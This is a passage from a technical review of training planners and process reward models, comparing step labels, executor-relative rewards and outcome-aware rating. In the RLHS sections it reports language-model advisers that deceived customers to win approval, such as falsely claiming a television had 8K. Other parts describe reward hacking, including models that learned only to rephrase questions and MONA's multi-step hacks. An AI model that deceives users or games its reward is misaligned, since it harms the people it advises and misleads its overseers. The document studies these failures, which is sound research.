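With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four attempts, the hard labels matched the human labels on 86 percent of 160 steps. Smaller completers produced labels further from the human ones. The labels were still good enough to train on. Rewarding each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on competition problems, compared with 31.3 percent when only the outcome was rewarded.

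Later work treats the labels' dependence on the completer as noise. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes correct steps that get a bad label because the completer fails afterwards, and wrong steps that get a good one because the completer corrects the error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) likewise finds the labels highly sensitive to the model that produces the completions. Labels that are wrong about whether a step is correct may still be accurate estimates of how well that particular completer does from that point.

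### One step, two finishers

Suppose a half-finished geometry solution could continue in two ways. It could switch to complex numbers, which is elegant and mathematically sound, or it could write out coordinates, which is longer but routine. With invented numbers, the chances of reaching the right answer might be:

| | Strong finisher | Weak finisher |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 50% | 40% |
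| After switching to complex numbers | 80% | 20% |
| After writing out coordinates | 60% | 55% |

Switching to complex numbers gains the strong finisher 30 points but loses the weak one 20, because the weak one keeps making sign errors. The step is therefore correctly labeled positive for the strong finisher and negative for the weak one.

A planner that writes the two steps equally often gives the weak finisher an average success rate of 37.5 percent. Training on the strong finisher's labels moves the planner towards complex numbers, and the weak finisher's success rate falls towards 20 percent. Training on the weak finisher's labels instead teaches the planner to write out coordinates, which lowers the strong finisher's success rate from an average of 70 percent to 60.

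Hard labels would hide much of this difference. In eight attempts after the switch to complex numbers, the weak finisher has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of getting at least one right answer, which is enough to earn the step a 1. The step would therefore usually get a 1 from both finishers, while its soft labels would be about 0.8 from the strong finisher and 0.2 from the weak one.

### Validity and usefulness

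A step is valid if it is correct given what comes before it, and this doesn't depend on the executor. It is useful if it raises the chance that a particular executor reaches the goal. The switch to complex numbers is valid, but it is useful only to the strong finisher.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, make nearly the same distinction, between models that judge whether a step is correct and models that predict future success. They trained reward models on labels from three sources and tested each in two ways. In the first test, the model had to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there was none. In the second, it had to choose one of eight solutions, and its choice was scored only by the final answer.

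| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding errors (F1 score) | Choosing a solution (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even though they were the smallest set. Completion labels were best for choosing solutions, but only by a point, and taking the most common answer scored 66.2 percent. The change in ranking fits the distinction, since a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer, but the scores for choosing solutions are too close to prove much.

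Human step labels mostly record whether a step is valid. Uesato and colleagues' annotators looked for incorrect statements and dead ends, and a dead end in their sense is a dead end no matter who continues the solution. Lightman and colleagues also asked about usefulness. Their labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. The distinction mattered in an early phase, when some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress".

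The instructions didn't specify whose progress counted. Labellers knew the final answer but had no success rates for any model that might continue the solution, so they presumably pictured a competent person. If so, a positive label means that the step is valid and would help such a person. The rater who approves of fetching a clean cloth from the drawer makes the same kind of judgement.

Even good steps from a stronger model may do little for a weaker one. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave each model the opening 20 to 80 percent of a stronger model's reasoning on maths problems it had solved at most once in eight tries. On the problems that were hard for all ten models tested, none then succeeded more than 9.2 percent of the time. On each model's own hard problems, the highest success rate was 35.0 percent. Success rates on coding were higher, up to 47.3 percent on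 the shared problems, but most of the coding guidance already contained the answer.

The hardest part of a problem may come after the guidance stops, and a fragment of another model's reasoning is not a plan written to be followed. Still, a rater could have approved every line of those openings and learned very little about whether the weaker model would finish. A model's general ability also doesn't reliably predict how well it handles other models' text. Li and Goyal inserted irrelevant reasoning into solutions the models could otherwise complete. Of the 15 models they tested, the one best at math recovered 33.4 percent of the time, while one of the smallest recovered 98.4 percent of the time.

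### Rewarding progress

If a step's label depends on who finishes, developers have to choose a finisher. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, worked out what makes a good one. They call the model in training the base policy, π, and the model that finishes solutions to produce labels the prover, μ. Let *s* be the problem and the steps so far, and *a* the next step. The value *Q*^μ(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the prover reaches the correct answer after that step. The advantage is the change the step makes,

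$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

where *V*^μ(*s*) is the prover's chance of success before the step. Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate *Q*. Setlur and colleagues argue for using *A* as well, because *Q* gives a step credit for the good work that came before it. Say one step lowers a promising solution's chances from 60 to 55 percent and another raises a weaker solution's chances from 30 to 50. A search that keeps the solution with the highest *Q* keeps the one that just got worse.

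When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's *Q* during training, the models learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem just as well from a rephrased question, so rephrasing has a high *Q* even though its advantage is zero.

Their reward for a step combines the two quantities:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The first term is the base policy's own chance of success, which training estimates from final answers. The second is the prover's progress, weighted by *α*. Using the base policy as its own prover adds nothing, because ordinary training on outcomes already favours steps with a high advantage under the base policy.

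A very weak prover fails before and after almost every step, so its advantages are close to zero. A very strong one succeeds before and after, with the same result. Setlur and colleagues vary the strength by letting the prover make *K* attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the prover can always recognise a right answer, the best of *K* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For a step that raises *p* from 10 to 20 percent, this gives:

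| Prover | Before the step | After the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Best of 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| Best of 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

The steps that help the prover also have to overlap reasonably well with those that help the base policy. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one small training update improves the base policy. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more between the steps the base policy might take, and falls when they conflict with the base policy's advantages.

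In the geometry example, the two terms of the reward conflict if the weak finisher is the base policy and the strong one is the prover. The combined reward is 0.20 + 0.30*α* for complex numbers and 0.55 + 0.10*α* for coordinates. The first term keeps the base policy on coordinates, which suit it better, until *α* exceeds 1.75. Above that, the prover's term outweighs the first, and the reward favors complex numbers.

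The experiments used versions of Google's Gemma with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters as base policies on competition mathematics. Searching step by step with the combined reward was over 8 percent more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, the combined reward gave over 7 percent higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone, and matched their accuracy with about a sixth as many samples.

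The best prover was often not the strongest. For the 2-billion-parameter model, best of 4 was a better prover in search than best of 2 or best of 32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as prover than with itself as prover. In reinforcement learning, the smallest model was the best prover for both base policies tested, even though both soon overtook it.

When a planner is trained against a frozen executor, as in Han and colleagues' work, the first term of the reward should be the executor's own success rate, even if another model gives a clearer signal. Setlur and colleagues' base policy finishes its own solutions, so it can learn to use a step that currently helps only the prover, but a frozen executor can't learn to do this. HAC similarly tests subgoals with the lower policy that will pursue them. A different prover could still help when the executor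 fails so often that almost every step scores zero. A best-of-4 version of the same executor seems safer than a much stronger model, since it amplifies differences between steps that already appear in the executor's results.

### Scorers that don't know who continues

Running completions for every step is slow, so developers usually train a reward model to predict the labels. The reward model's input includes the problem and the steps, but not which model will finish the solution. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in *Know What You Don't Know* by comparing a leading reward model's scores with six models' actual success rates from the same points.

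The scores were mostly too optimistic. On a standard set of competition problems, the average gap was 28 percentage points for Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest model, and 10 for Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest. On harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the gaps ranged from 24 to 51 points. One of the better models had the largest AIME gap, so the finishing model's weakness isn't the only cause.

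Park and colleagues then used the scores to decide how many attempts each problem needed. With the original scores, every model got about one attempt per problem, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 23 percent of the standard problems. After they retrained the scorer on the results of actual completions, Llama got about 41 attempts per problem and Qwen-2.5-7B about 15. Llama's accuracy rose to 46 percent, close to the 48 percent it reached with 64 attempts on every problem.

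A poorly calibrated reward model can still guide a planner if it ranks steps correctly, but rankings seem to get worse too. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that reward models chose worse answers when they scored solutions from models unlike those in their training data. Further training of the model that writes the solutions can create the same mismatch. Before that model underwent reinforcement learning, selecting solutions with Wang and colleagues' reward model scored 37.3 percent on competition problems, compared with 35.1 percent for majority voting. Afterwards, the reward model scored 41.1 percent and majority voting 42.3 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model.

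### Steps in agent tasks

When an agent browses the web or works in a kitchen, a step's usefulness matters more because its validity is harder to define. *AgentPRM* (2025) notes that an agent's actions have no clear-cut correctness. Clicking a link, for example, is neither true nor false, and whether it helps depends on what the agent does on the next page. The method therefore scores each action by its promise, meaning the chance of eventual success, and by its progress. These scores resemble the action value *Q* and the advantage *A* in reinforcement learning.

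Such scores also go out of date. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), using a reward model to select actions greatly improved the first two versions of an agent but helped later versions much less. The later agents may have behaved too differently from the one whose runs trained the reward model, or the reward model may have been trained on too few runs.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) estimates the advantage of each step by comparing an agent trained with reinforcement learning with the model it started from, so it doesn't need to train a separate scorer. The exponential formula for training suggests why this can work. If training multiplies a step's probability according to its worth, then the change in probability contains information about that worth. But this is the step's worth to the trained agent, so a planner that used these scores for a different executor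 would have the same problem as in the geometry example.

Comparing a scorer with human judgements may not reveal the problem. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robots, warns that a checker can match human judgements on ordinary runs but fail on the unusual runs that training favours. It recommends judging a checker by how well the robot performs after training on the checker's scores.

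## Training planners with and without the executor in the loop

Several research groups have trained planners on different rewards and then measured how well an executor performed with the resulting plans. The rewards came from language models, learned scorers and automatic checks, and people didn't rate the plans during training in any of these experiments. The results therefore show how the kind of reward affects the executor's performance, but not how well people would supply that reward.

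### Approval multiplied by uplift

Han and colleagues' TraceLift method rewards a plan partly for how good it looks and partly for how much it helps the executor. The planner reasons through a maths or programming problem without giving the final answer. A frozen executor from the same model family reads this reasoning and writes the answer or the program, and an automatic check marks the result right or wrong. A learned scorer, which sees the problem and the reasoning but not the result, rates the reasoning's quality from 0 to 1.

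To train the scorer, Han and colleagues collected sound reasoning for 6,000 problems, then used language models to plant errors in copies of it and to grade every version. On held-out maths problems, the scorer ranked the sound version above a flawed one 99 percent of the time. It resembles a careful rater who has no information about the executor.

The reward for a plan is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,u$$

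*S* is 1 if the executor's result passes the check and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the quality score. The uplift *u* is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate on the same problem without a plan. Han and colleagues estimate each rate from three runs.

One of their test problems asks for a Fibonacci number. The recursive definition is correct, but a program that follows it literally repeats so much work that it can run out of time. A plan that keeps the last two numbers and updates them in a loop avoids this. Suppose the scorer likes the elegance of the recursive plan and gives it 0.9, against 0.4 for the loop. Suppose also that the executor succeeds 50 percent of the time without a plan, 30 percent with the recursive plan and 70 percent with the loop. The average rewards would then be:

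| Reward | Recursive plan | Loop plan |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score alone | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Half execution, half quality | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Execution alone | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| TraceLift | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Under the first two rewards, training favours the plan that works less well. Under TraceLift, a high quality score raises the reward only if the plan helps the executor. If the plan makes no difference, the score adds nothing, and if the plan makes the executor perform worse, a higher score increases the penalty.

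On code, TraceLift beat training on execution alone by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points in three model families. On maths, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.5 points. In the last part of code training for one model, TraceLift's plans averaged 136 tokens, compared with 166 under execution alone, so longer plans don't explain the gains.

### Quality without uplift

Han and colleagues didn't train a planner on the quality score alone, so their results don't show what approval does by itself. Their closest experiment replaces *qu* with *q*, so half of the reward still depends on execution. The table shows average scores on four code benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B.

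| Reward used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained planner) | 50.5% |
| Execution alone | 52.3% |
| Half execution, half quality | 51.6% |
| Quality times uplift, without the execution half | 52.7% |
| TraceLift | 54.9% |

A planner trained on both execution and the blind quality score did slightly worse than one trained on execution alone, though still better than an untrained planner. But on HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks, it scored three points below the untrained planner. Han and colleagues explain that a plan can be coherent but too abstract for the executor, or can leave out a detail the executor needs.

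The overall gap of 0.7 points is too small to establish harm, since a difference of that size could easily come from chance variation between training runs. In another experiment, Han and colleagues kept the uplift but replaced the learned scorer with a language model prompted to grade the plans, which gave a perfect score to 573 of 600. When *q* is almost always 1, the reward ranks plans for the same problem in nearly the same order as execution alone, yet this planner also finished 0.7 points behind the one trained on execution alone. TraceLift's lead of 2.6 points is larger and recurs across model families. The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that a quality score helps when it is tied to uplift, but only weak evidence that it does harm otherwise.

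### Rewarding the text of the plan

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnchor*, came closer to training on approval alone. Their agent answers hard questions by searching the web. When they fixed its first step and let it continue from there several times, its success rate was 24 to 31 points lower after a wrong first step than after a right one, so they trained the first plan separately.

A language model scores this plan from 0 to 5 on each of six criteria, such as whether it covers every condition in the question and whether someone could carry it out as written. Another language model drafted the criteria from earlier successful and failed runs, and people corrected them until the scores agreed well with human judgement. The plan is scored before anyone has run it, but because the criteria draw on those earlier runs, the scorer has more to go on than a rater with no information about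 how plans turn out.

Yu and colleagues compared three ways of training a 30-billion-parameter model and tested the results on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions.

| Training | Plan covers the question | Plan fits the goal | Right on first try | Right within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 36.0 | 61.2 | 44.0% | 65.0% |
| Plan scores only | 48.2 | 67.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% |
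| Plan scores, then final answers | 50.2 | 67.0 | 46.0% | 67.5% |

Compared with training on final answers, training on plan scores produced plans that scored much better but didn't lead to more right answers. The difference on the first try is small, and in one place Yu and colleagues also give 42.0 percent for training on final answers, which would make it a tie. The eight-point difference within three tries is harder to dismiss. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether training on plan scores alone made the agent better or worse than before training.

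The last row of the table is evidence for plan scores. When Yu and colleagues used final answers as the reward in both stages of the same two-stage schedule, the agent got 43.3 percent right on the first try, compared with 46.0 percent when plan scores guided the first stage. On questions this hard, every attempt may fail, which leaves the planner nothing to learn from final answers. Plan scores can still separate a careful plan from a careless one. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, however, agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters did slightly better when final answers guided both stages.

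In *WebAnchor*, the same model writes the plan and carries it out, so training on plan scores may also have changed how well it executes plans. A frozen executor would have separated the effect on planning from the effect on execution.

*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) trains a planner for long research reports, using a reward that never depends on the model that writes the final report. The planner draws up a graph in which some nodes are web searches, others combine the findings, and a last node writes the report. A language model lists in advance what a good report should cover. The planner earns reward when the text of its nodes resembles the items on that list, when its searches differ from each other, and when the graph is broad and well connected.

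One part of the reward for breadth is 1 − 1/*k* for a plan with *k* searches. It rises from 0.5 for two searches to 0.9 for ten, whether or not the answering model can use ten sets of results. The planner receives its search results before revising the plan, which gives it some information about what the web can supply but none about what the answering model can do with it. The finished system scored 5.1 to 8.0 points higher than comparable open systems, but that difference also reflects separate training of the answering model, so it doesn't show how much the planner's reward contributed.

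*PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of reward. In the second of three training stages, the language model DeepSeek-V3 scores each plan from 1 to 5 for correctness, executability and format, and a separate score reflects whether the agent completed the task efficiently. The executability score depends partly on whether the executor's actions matched the plan. The third stage drops the plan score and rewards only correct formatting and the result of the whole run.

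Lu and colleagues found that the plan score rose in the second stage of training, dipped when the third began, and then climbed again. They suspect that the planner was adjusting to what the executor could do. If so, the plans the judge scored highly were close to, but not exactly, what the executor needed. However, DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the environment during training and graded the final tests, so the results may partly reflect that model's preferences.

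Lu and colleagues also trained a separate planner and executor and compared them with a single model that does both jobs. The separate pair scored about 3.9 points lower on average. But the pair hadn't gone through the joint third stage, so the gap may come from the lack of joint training and not from the separation itself.

### Learning inside the running system

Another approach is to reward the planner only for the final result, without scoring its plans. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called AgentFlow. At each turn, the planner sets a subgoal and picks a tool, such as a web search or a Python program. A second module runs the tool, a third checks whether the system has enough information, and a fourth writes the answer. All four start as the same 7-billion-parameter model, and training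 updates only the planner. A planner that directs other models like this is often called an orchestrator.

A language model compares the final answer with the known correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Every decision the planner made during the run receives that same reward. Li and colleagues kept the other modules fixed and compared four planners on six benchmarks:

| Planner | Change in average accuracy |
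|---|---|
| Untrained 7-billion-parameter model | (starting point, 38.5%) |
| GPT-4o, also untrained for this system | +5.8 points |
| 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-4o | −19.0 points |
| 7-billion-parameter model trained on final results | +17.2 points |

Li and colleagues found that training the planner on results helped more than replacing it with a much larger model. The trained planner also learned which tools to use for which questions. On medical questions, Google searches fell from 66 to 11 percent of tool calls, while searches of Wikipedia and of particular web pages rose from zero to a combined 79 percent.

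The large loss from imitation is only indirect evidence against training planners on approval without an executor. With approval, a rater compares plans that the planner wrote, and training shifts the planner towards plans it already produces some of the time. Imitation trains the planner to reproduce another model's text word by word, in situations that the other model reached, so the examples may not show how to recover when the smaller model makes a mistake that GPT-4o wouldn't have made.

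GPT-4o's plans also worked with the other modules, since accuracy rose when GPT-4o did the planning itself. The loss probably came from the copying, not from unworkable plans. A direct test would be to train the same planner with the same algorithm, but on ratings of its individual steps instead of final answers.

### Choosing whose success to reward

The choice of executor affects the reward too. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* introduces EAGLET, which uses two versions of the same small language model as executors. One is a novice at the tasks, and the other is an expert already trained on them with reinforcement learning. Both stay frozen, and each attempts the task with and without the plan.

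A plan earns credit from an executor only if the executor gets further with the plan than without it. EAGLET then multiplies that credit by

$$1.2^{\,n-m}$$

where *n* is the number of actions the executor took without the plan and *m* the number it took with it. If a plan turns a failed run of 12 actions into a successful run of 9, it earns 1.2³, or about 1.73. A successful run of 14 actions would earn only 0.69. The two executors' rewards are added together, and the planner also earns a point for correct formatting.

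The next table compares rewards for the planner. The test used 274 household tasks in ALFWorld. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, carried out the plans.

| Reward for the planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 79.6% |
| Novice's completion rate | 81.5% |
| Novice's gain from the plan | 82.7% |
| Expert's gain from the plan | 80.0% |
| Both executors' gains | 84.0% |
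| Gains of novice, expert and a third, middling executor | 83.4% |

One percentage point is fewer than three tasks, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. The low result for the expert alone is more informative, because training with that reward barely improved on a planner without reinforcement learning. An ALFWorld task either succeeds or fails, so a plan can improve the result only where the executor would have failed without it. If the expert completes 90 percent of tasks unaided, the planner can earn credit on only about one in ten. Setlur and colleagues found a similar problem with very strong provers.

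*A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* also points to the undeserved credit a poor plan can get when a capable executor succeeds despite it. This explains less here, because an expert that would have succeeded anyway shows no gain from the plan.

### Moving the planner to another executor

EAGLET's planner was useful to several executors besides the one it trained with, although a planner could learn to write plans that suit only its training executor. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld tasks in rooms that the planner hadn't seen in training.

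| Executor | Without plans | With EAGLET's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the novice in training) | 28.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 90.7% |

The novice gained the most, but it also had the most room to improve. GPT-5 gained seven points from a planner trained only with two versions of the small Llama model. However, the expert version of Llama completed more of these tasks without plans (88.6 percent) than GPT-5 did. The planner's transfer to GPT-5 is encouraging for developers who expect to change executors, since labels based on an old executor's results can go out of date.

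One recorded task shows why the plans may transfer. Asked to put a hot cup in a cabinet, GPT-4.1 without a plan heated a mug instead and failed after 30 actions. With EAGLET's plan, which began with searching for a cup, it finished in 16. Looking for the right object helps any executor. A lesson such as "avoid drawers, because this gripper drops things" would be much less likely to help a different robot, but text-based household tasks offer few such lessons.

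The results also don't show how much performance a planner loses by being general. Researchers could measure this by training one planner with executor A and another with executor B, then testing both with each executor. If each planner did best with its own executor, the difference would show how much it had learned about that executor in particular. EAGLET's comparison of rewards used GPT-4.1 as the executor in every test, so it shows how well each planner transfers but not how well it would have done with the executor it was trained with.

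Han and colleagues tested a smaller change of executor on maths by letting the trained planner finish its own solutions instead of passing them to the frozen model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the planner trained with TraceLift scored 70.2 percent when it finished its own solutions and 69.2 percent with the frozen executor. The training hadn't produced reasoning that only the frozen model could use, although the two models started out the same.

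Other evidence suggests that the match between planner and executor does matter. *Plan-and-Patch* cites work by Zambrano and colleagues (2026), who wrote plans for web agents as subgoals, narratives, pseudocode and checklists. The agents' performance depended on both the format and the pairing of planner with executor. A new executor might therefore need the same plan in a different form.

The EAGLET experiments also include MPO, a planner that learned partly from plans people had checked and corrected. MPO's plans raised the small Llama model's average score across all tasks from 39.5 to 55.5, but GPT-5's only from 84.5 to 85.1. EAGLET's plans raised them to 59.4 and 88.1. The two planners differ in several ways, and correcting a plan isn't the same as rating it. Even so, the human corrections helped the weak executor far more than the strong one.

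### Noise and cost

A single run is poor evidence of how good a plan is. Suppose an executor completes one plan 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent. If it tries each once, the better plan comes out ahead 32 percent of the time, the worse one 12 percent, and they tie the other 56 percent. With three tries each, the better plan comes out ahead 54 percent of the time, but the worse one still does 15 percent.

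TraceLift estimates a plan's uplift from three runs with the plan and three without, so the standard error can be as large as 0.41. Late in training, the average uplift was about 0.08. The planner still improved because training averages over thousands of these estimates.

More runs didn't clearly help, although they should make each estimate better. Han and colleagues got an average code score of 53.8 percent with one run of each kind, 54.9 with three and 53.2 with five. They suggest that averaging over five runs weakened the contrast between plans. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the pattern, since the scores vary by less than two points.

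This noise is less dangerous than a blind rater's mistakes because it has no consistent direction, whereas a blind rater who overrates recursive plans keeps pushing the planner towards them. In the earlier calculation, training does harm when the reward and the executor-relative value covary negatively, and independent noise doesn't change that covariance. A planner rewarded for noisy results therefore still moves, on average, towards plans that work better for its executor, though more slowly.

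But running plans is expensive. EAGLET's planner writes eight plans for each task, and two executors try each one, for a total of 16 runs plus those without a plan. Each run can take up to 30 actions in ALFWorld. Training the planner was still cheaper than training the executor itself, which took about 400 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 50. But the researchers used small open models as executors during training because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 would have cost too much. Developers may often be unable to train a planner with the executor they intend to use, and thousands of runs are not feasible for slow work such as research projects.

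Substitutes for real execution bring back some of the problems with training on approval. In *PilotRL*, DeepSeek-V3 simulates the environment, so a plan counts as successful if DeepSeek-V3 predicts that it would work. Showing raters real results still leaves some risk, because a planner can learn to make results look better than they are.

### When the executor is at fault

Hussain and colleagues deliberately kept the answering model out of the planner's reward. They argue that one can't tell from a bad report's score whether the plan or the answering model was at fault. Finding the cause can be hard even with a full record of the run. The system in *Plan-and-Patch* asks the executor to identify the faulty part of a failed plan, and the step where the failure appears isn't always the step that needs fixing.

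AgentFlow reduces this problem, without eliminating it, by comparing several attempts at the same question. Suppose the planner makes eight attempts and two succeed. Training normalises the rewards to average zero, which gives each decision in a successful attempt about +1.73 and each decision in a failed one about −0.58. A good opening move is therefore penalised whenever the attempt later fails. But if four attempts used that opening, including both successes, it receives +2.31 in total and the openings of the other four receive −2.31, so training still reinforces the good opening overall.

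The method stops working when all eight attempts fail, because every decision then gets zero. *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that can learn from such failures. The planner writes weekly diets for people with several chronic illnesses, a program adjusts the portions, and the result is checked automatically against rules a dietitian approved. A later version that breaks fewer rules than the first, and no new ones, becomes a training example even if it still fails overall. This gave one model 4.7 times as many full plans to learn from.

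Wu and colleagues also compared training the planner on its original proposals with training it on versions the executor had adjusted. Training on the adjusted plans led to 41 percent fewer rule violations. Their executor is a solver and a rule checker, not a learned model, and it repairs plans as well as testing them. With a learned executor, developers might similarly train the planner on corrected plans that the executor had completed.

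Whether it is fair to mark a plan down for the executor's failures depends on whether the executor will be trained further. If it will stay frozen, the plan's score should include its regular failures, since users will encounter them too. Hussain and colleagues train their answering model after the planner, so marking plans down for that model's early mistakes could teach the planner to avoid work the model would soon be able to do. But they don't train the planner again after the answering model improves, so it can't learn to avoid any plans that are still too hard for that model.

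## Should raters see what happened? Two experiments with opposite advice

The planners in those training runs learned from results without anyone rating their plans. People could also rate a plan after seeing how it turned out, but two papers from 2025 disagree about whether they should. One recommends showing raters the outcome, because otherwise the text can mislead them. The other recommends keeping outcomes out of the rating, because training will reinforce any way of making an outcome look good. Neither had people rate plans for a learned executor, though the second includes an experiment that comes close.

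### Showing raters a simulated outcome

A rater who hasn't seen the outcome has to predict it, and the text under review can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings teaches a model to raise people's expectations, whether or not it serves them well. In the paper's remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model simulates what would happen next and the rater sees the result before giving feedback.

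They define two values for a conversation between a person and an AI adviser. Let *z* be the person's state of mind after the conversation, *s* the state of the world, and *EU*(*s*, *z*) the benefit to expect when someone in that state of mind acts in that world. The foresight value is

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\bigl[EU(s,z)\bigr]$$

where *b* is what the person now believes about the world. The hindsight value is

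$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\bigl[EU(s,z)\bigr]$$

where *P* is what the simulator believes. A false claim by the adviser can change *b*, but it can't change *P* as long as the simulator never reads the conversation.

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Set A ($1,860) and set C ($1,438) both have 8K, but the listing for set B ($1,010) doesn't state the resolution. An adviser trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. Suppose the cheapest suitable set is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one is worth −1. The foresight value is 1, because the customer believes the adviser and expects B to be the cheapest suitable set. If the simulator assigns B a one-in-five chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

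The advisers were small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each could see the price and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided whether to buy, and then said which of two shops had given better service. About 10,000 of these comparisons replaced human ratings in training. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before comparing the shops.

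Liang and colleagues measured true utility separately. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so set A would score 0.77. For Llama-2-7B trained with reinforcement learning, the results were:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
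| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, following the adviser was better than buying nothing, but only slightly. Even the adviser's own small model worked as a simulator, although it predicted outcomes less accurately. Results were similar with direct preference optimisation, where true utility was −0.51 with immediate feedback and +0.18 with hindsight. Immediate feedback also lowered true utility in tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

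The customers learned only about the product they had bought, so false claims about the other products could go unnoticed. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but an adviser trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. That model's racks did adjust, so the outcome didn't reveal that the cheaper model had them too. Similarly, a rater who watches the robot succeed with the clean cloth doesn't learn whether the sponge would have been quicker.

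A simulation also has to stop somewhere, so it can miss outcomes that arrive late. Liang and colleagues prove that the largest possible error from stopping early shrinks by a constant factor with each further step simulated. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, ten more steps cut that error by about two thirds.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B as shopping advisers on 200 people, 100 for each version. Participants received a requirement, questioned the adviser, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

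| | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer with only those ratings couldn't have told which adviser was better. The second ratings separated them clearly. This is good evidence that seeing outcomes improves people's judgements when the outcomes are easy to read. However, the feedback used to train the advisers came from the simulated customer, not from these ratings. In a separate check with 30 people on each of ten scenarios, that model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice every time, but ten scenarios is a small sample.

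In this study, the person carries out the advice, and buying a television is easy. The customers misjudged what the purchase would be worth, not whether they could complete it. For a robot, the simulator would have to predict how often a particular gripper can open a particular drawer, and there is no particular reason to expect a general language model to do that accurately.

Hiding the text from the simulator is also harder with a planner, because predicting what an executor will do with a plan requires reading the plan. A developer could have the real executor read the plan and choose its actions, then give only those actions to the simulator. A sentence such as "the drawer opens easily" could then influence the simulator only through the executor's actions.

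### Keeping outcomes out of the rating

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry about reward hacking that takes several steps. An early step sets something up, a later step collects the reward, and neither would earn it alone. People may find nothing wrong with either step. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still discover the combination, because it chooses each action *a* in state *s* to maximise the current reward plus the rewards that follow:

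$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr]$$

where *γ* sets how much later rewards count. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the sum with a forecast:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

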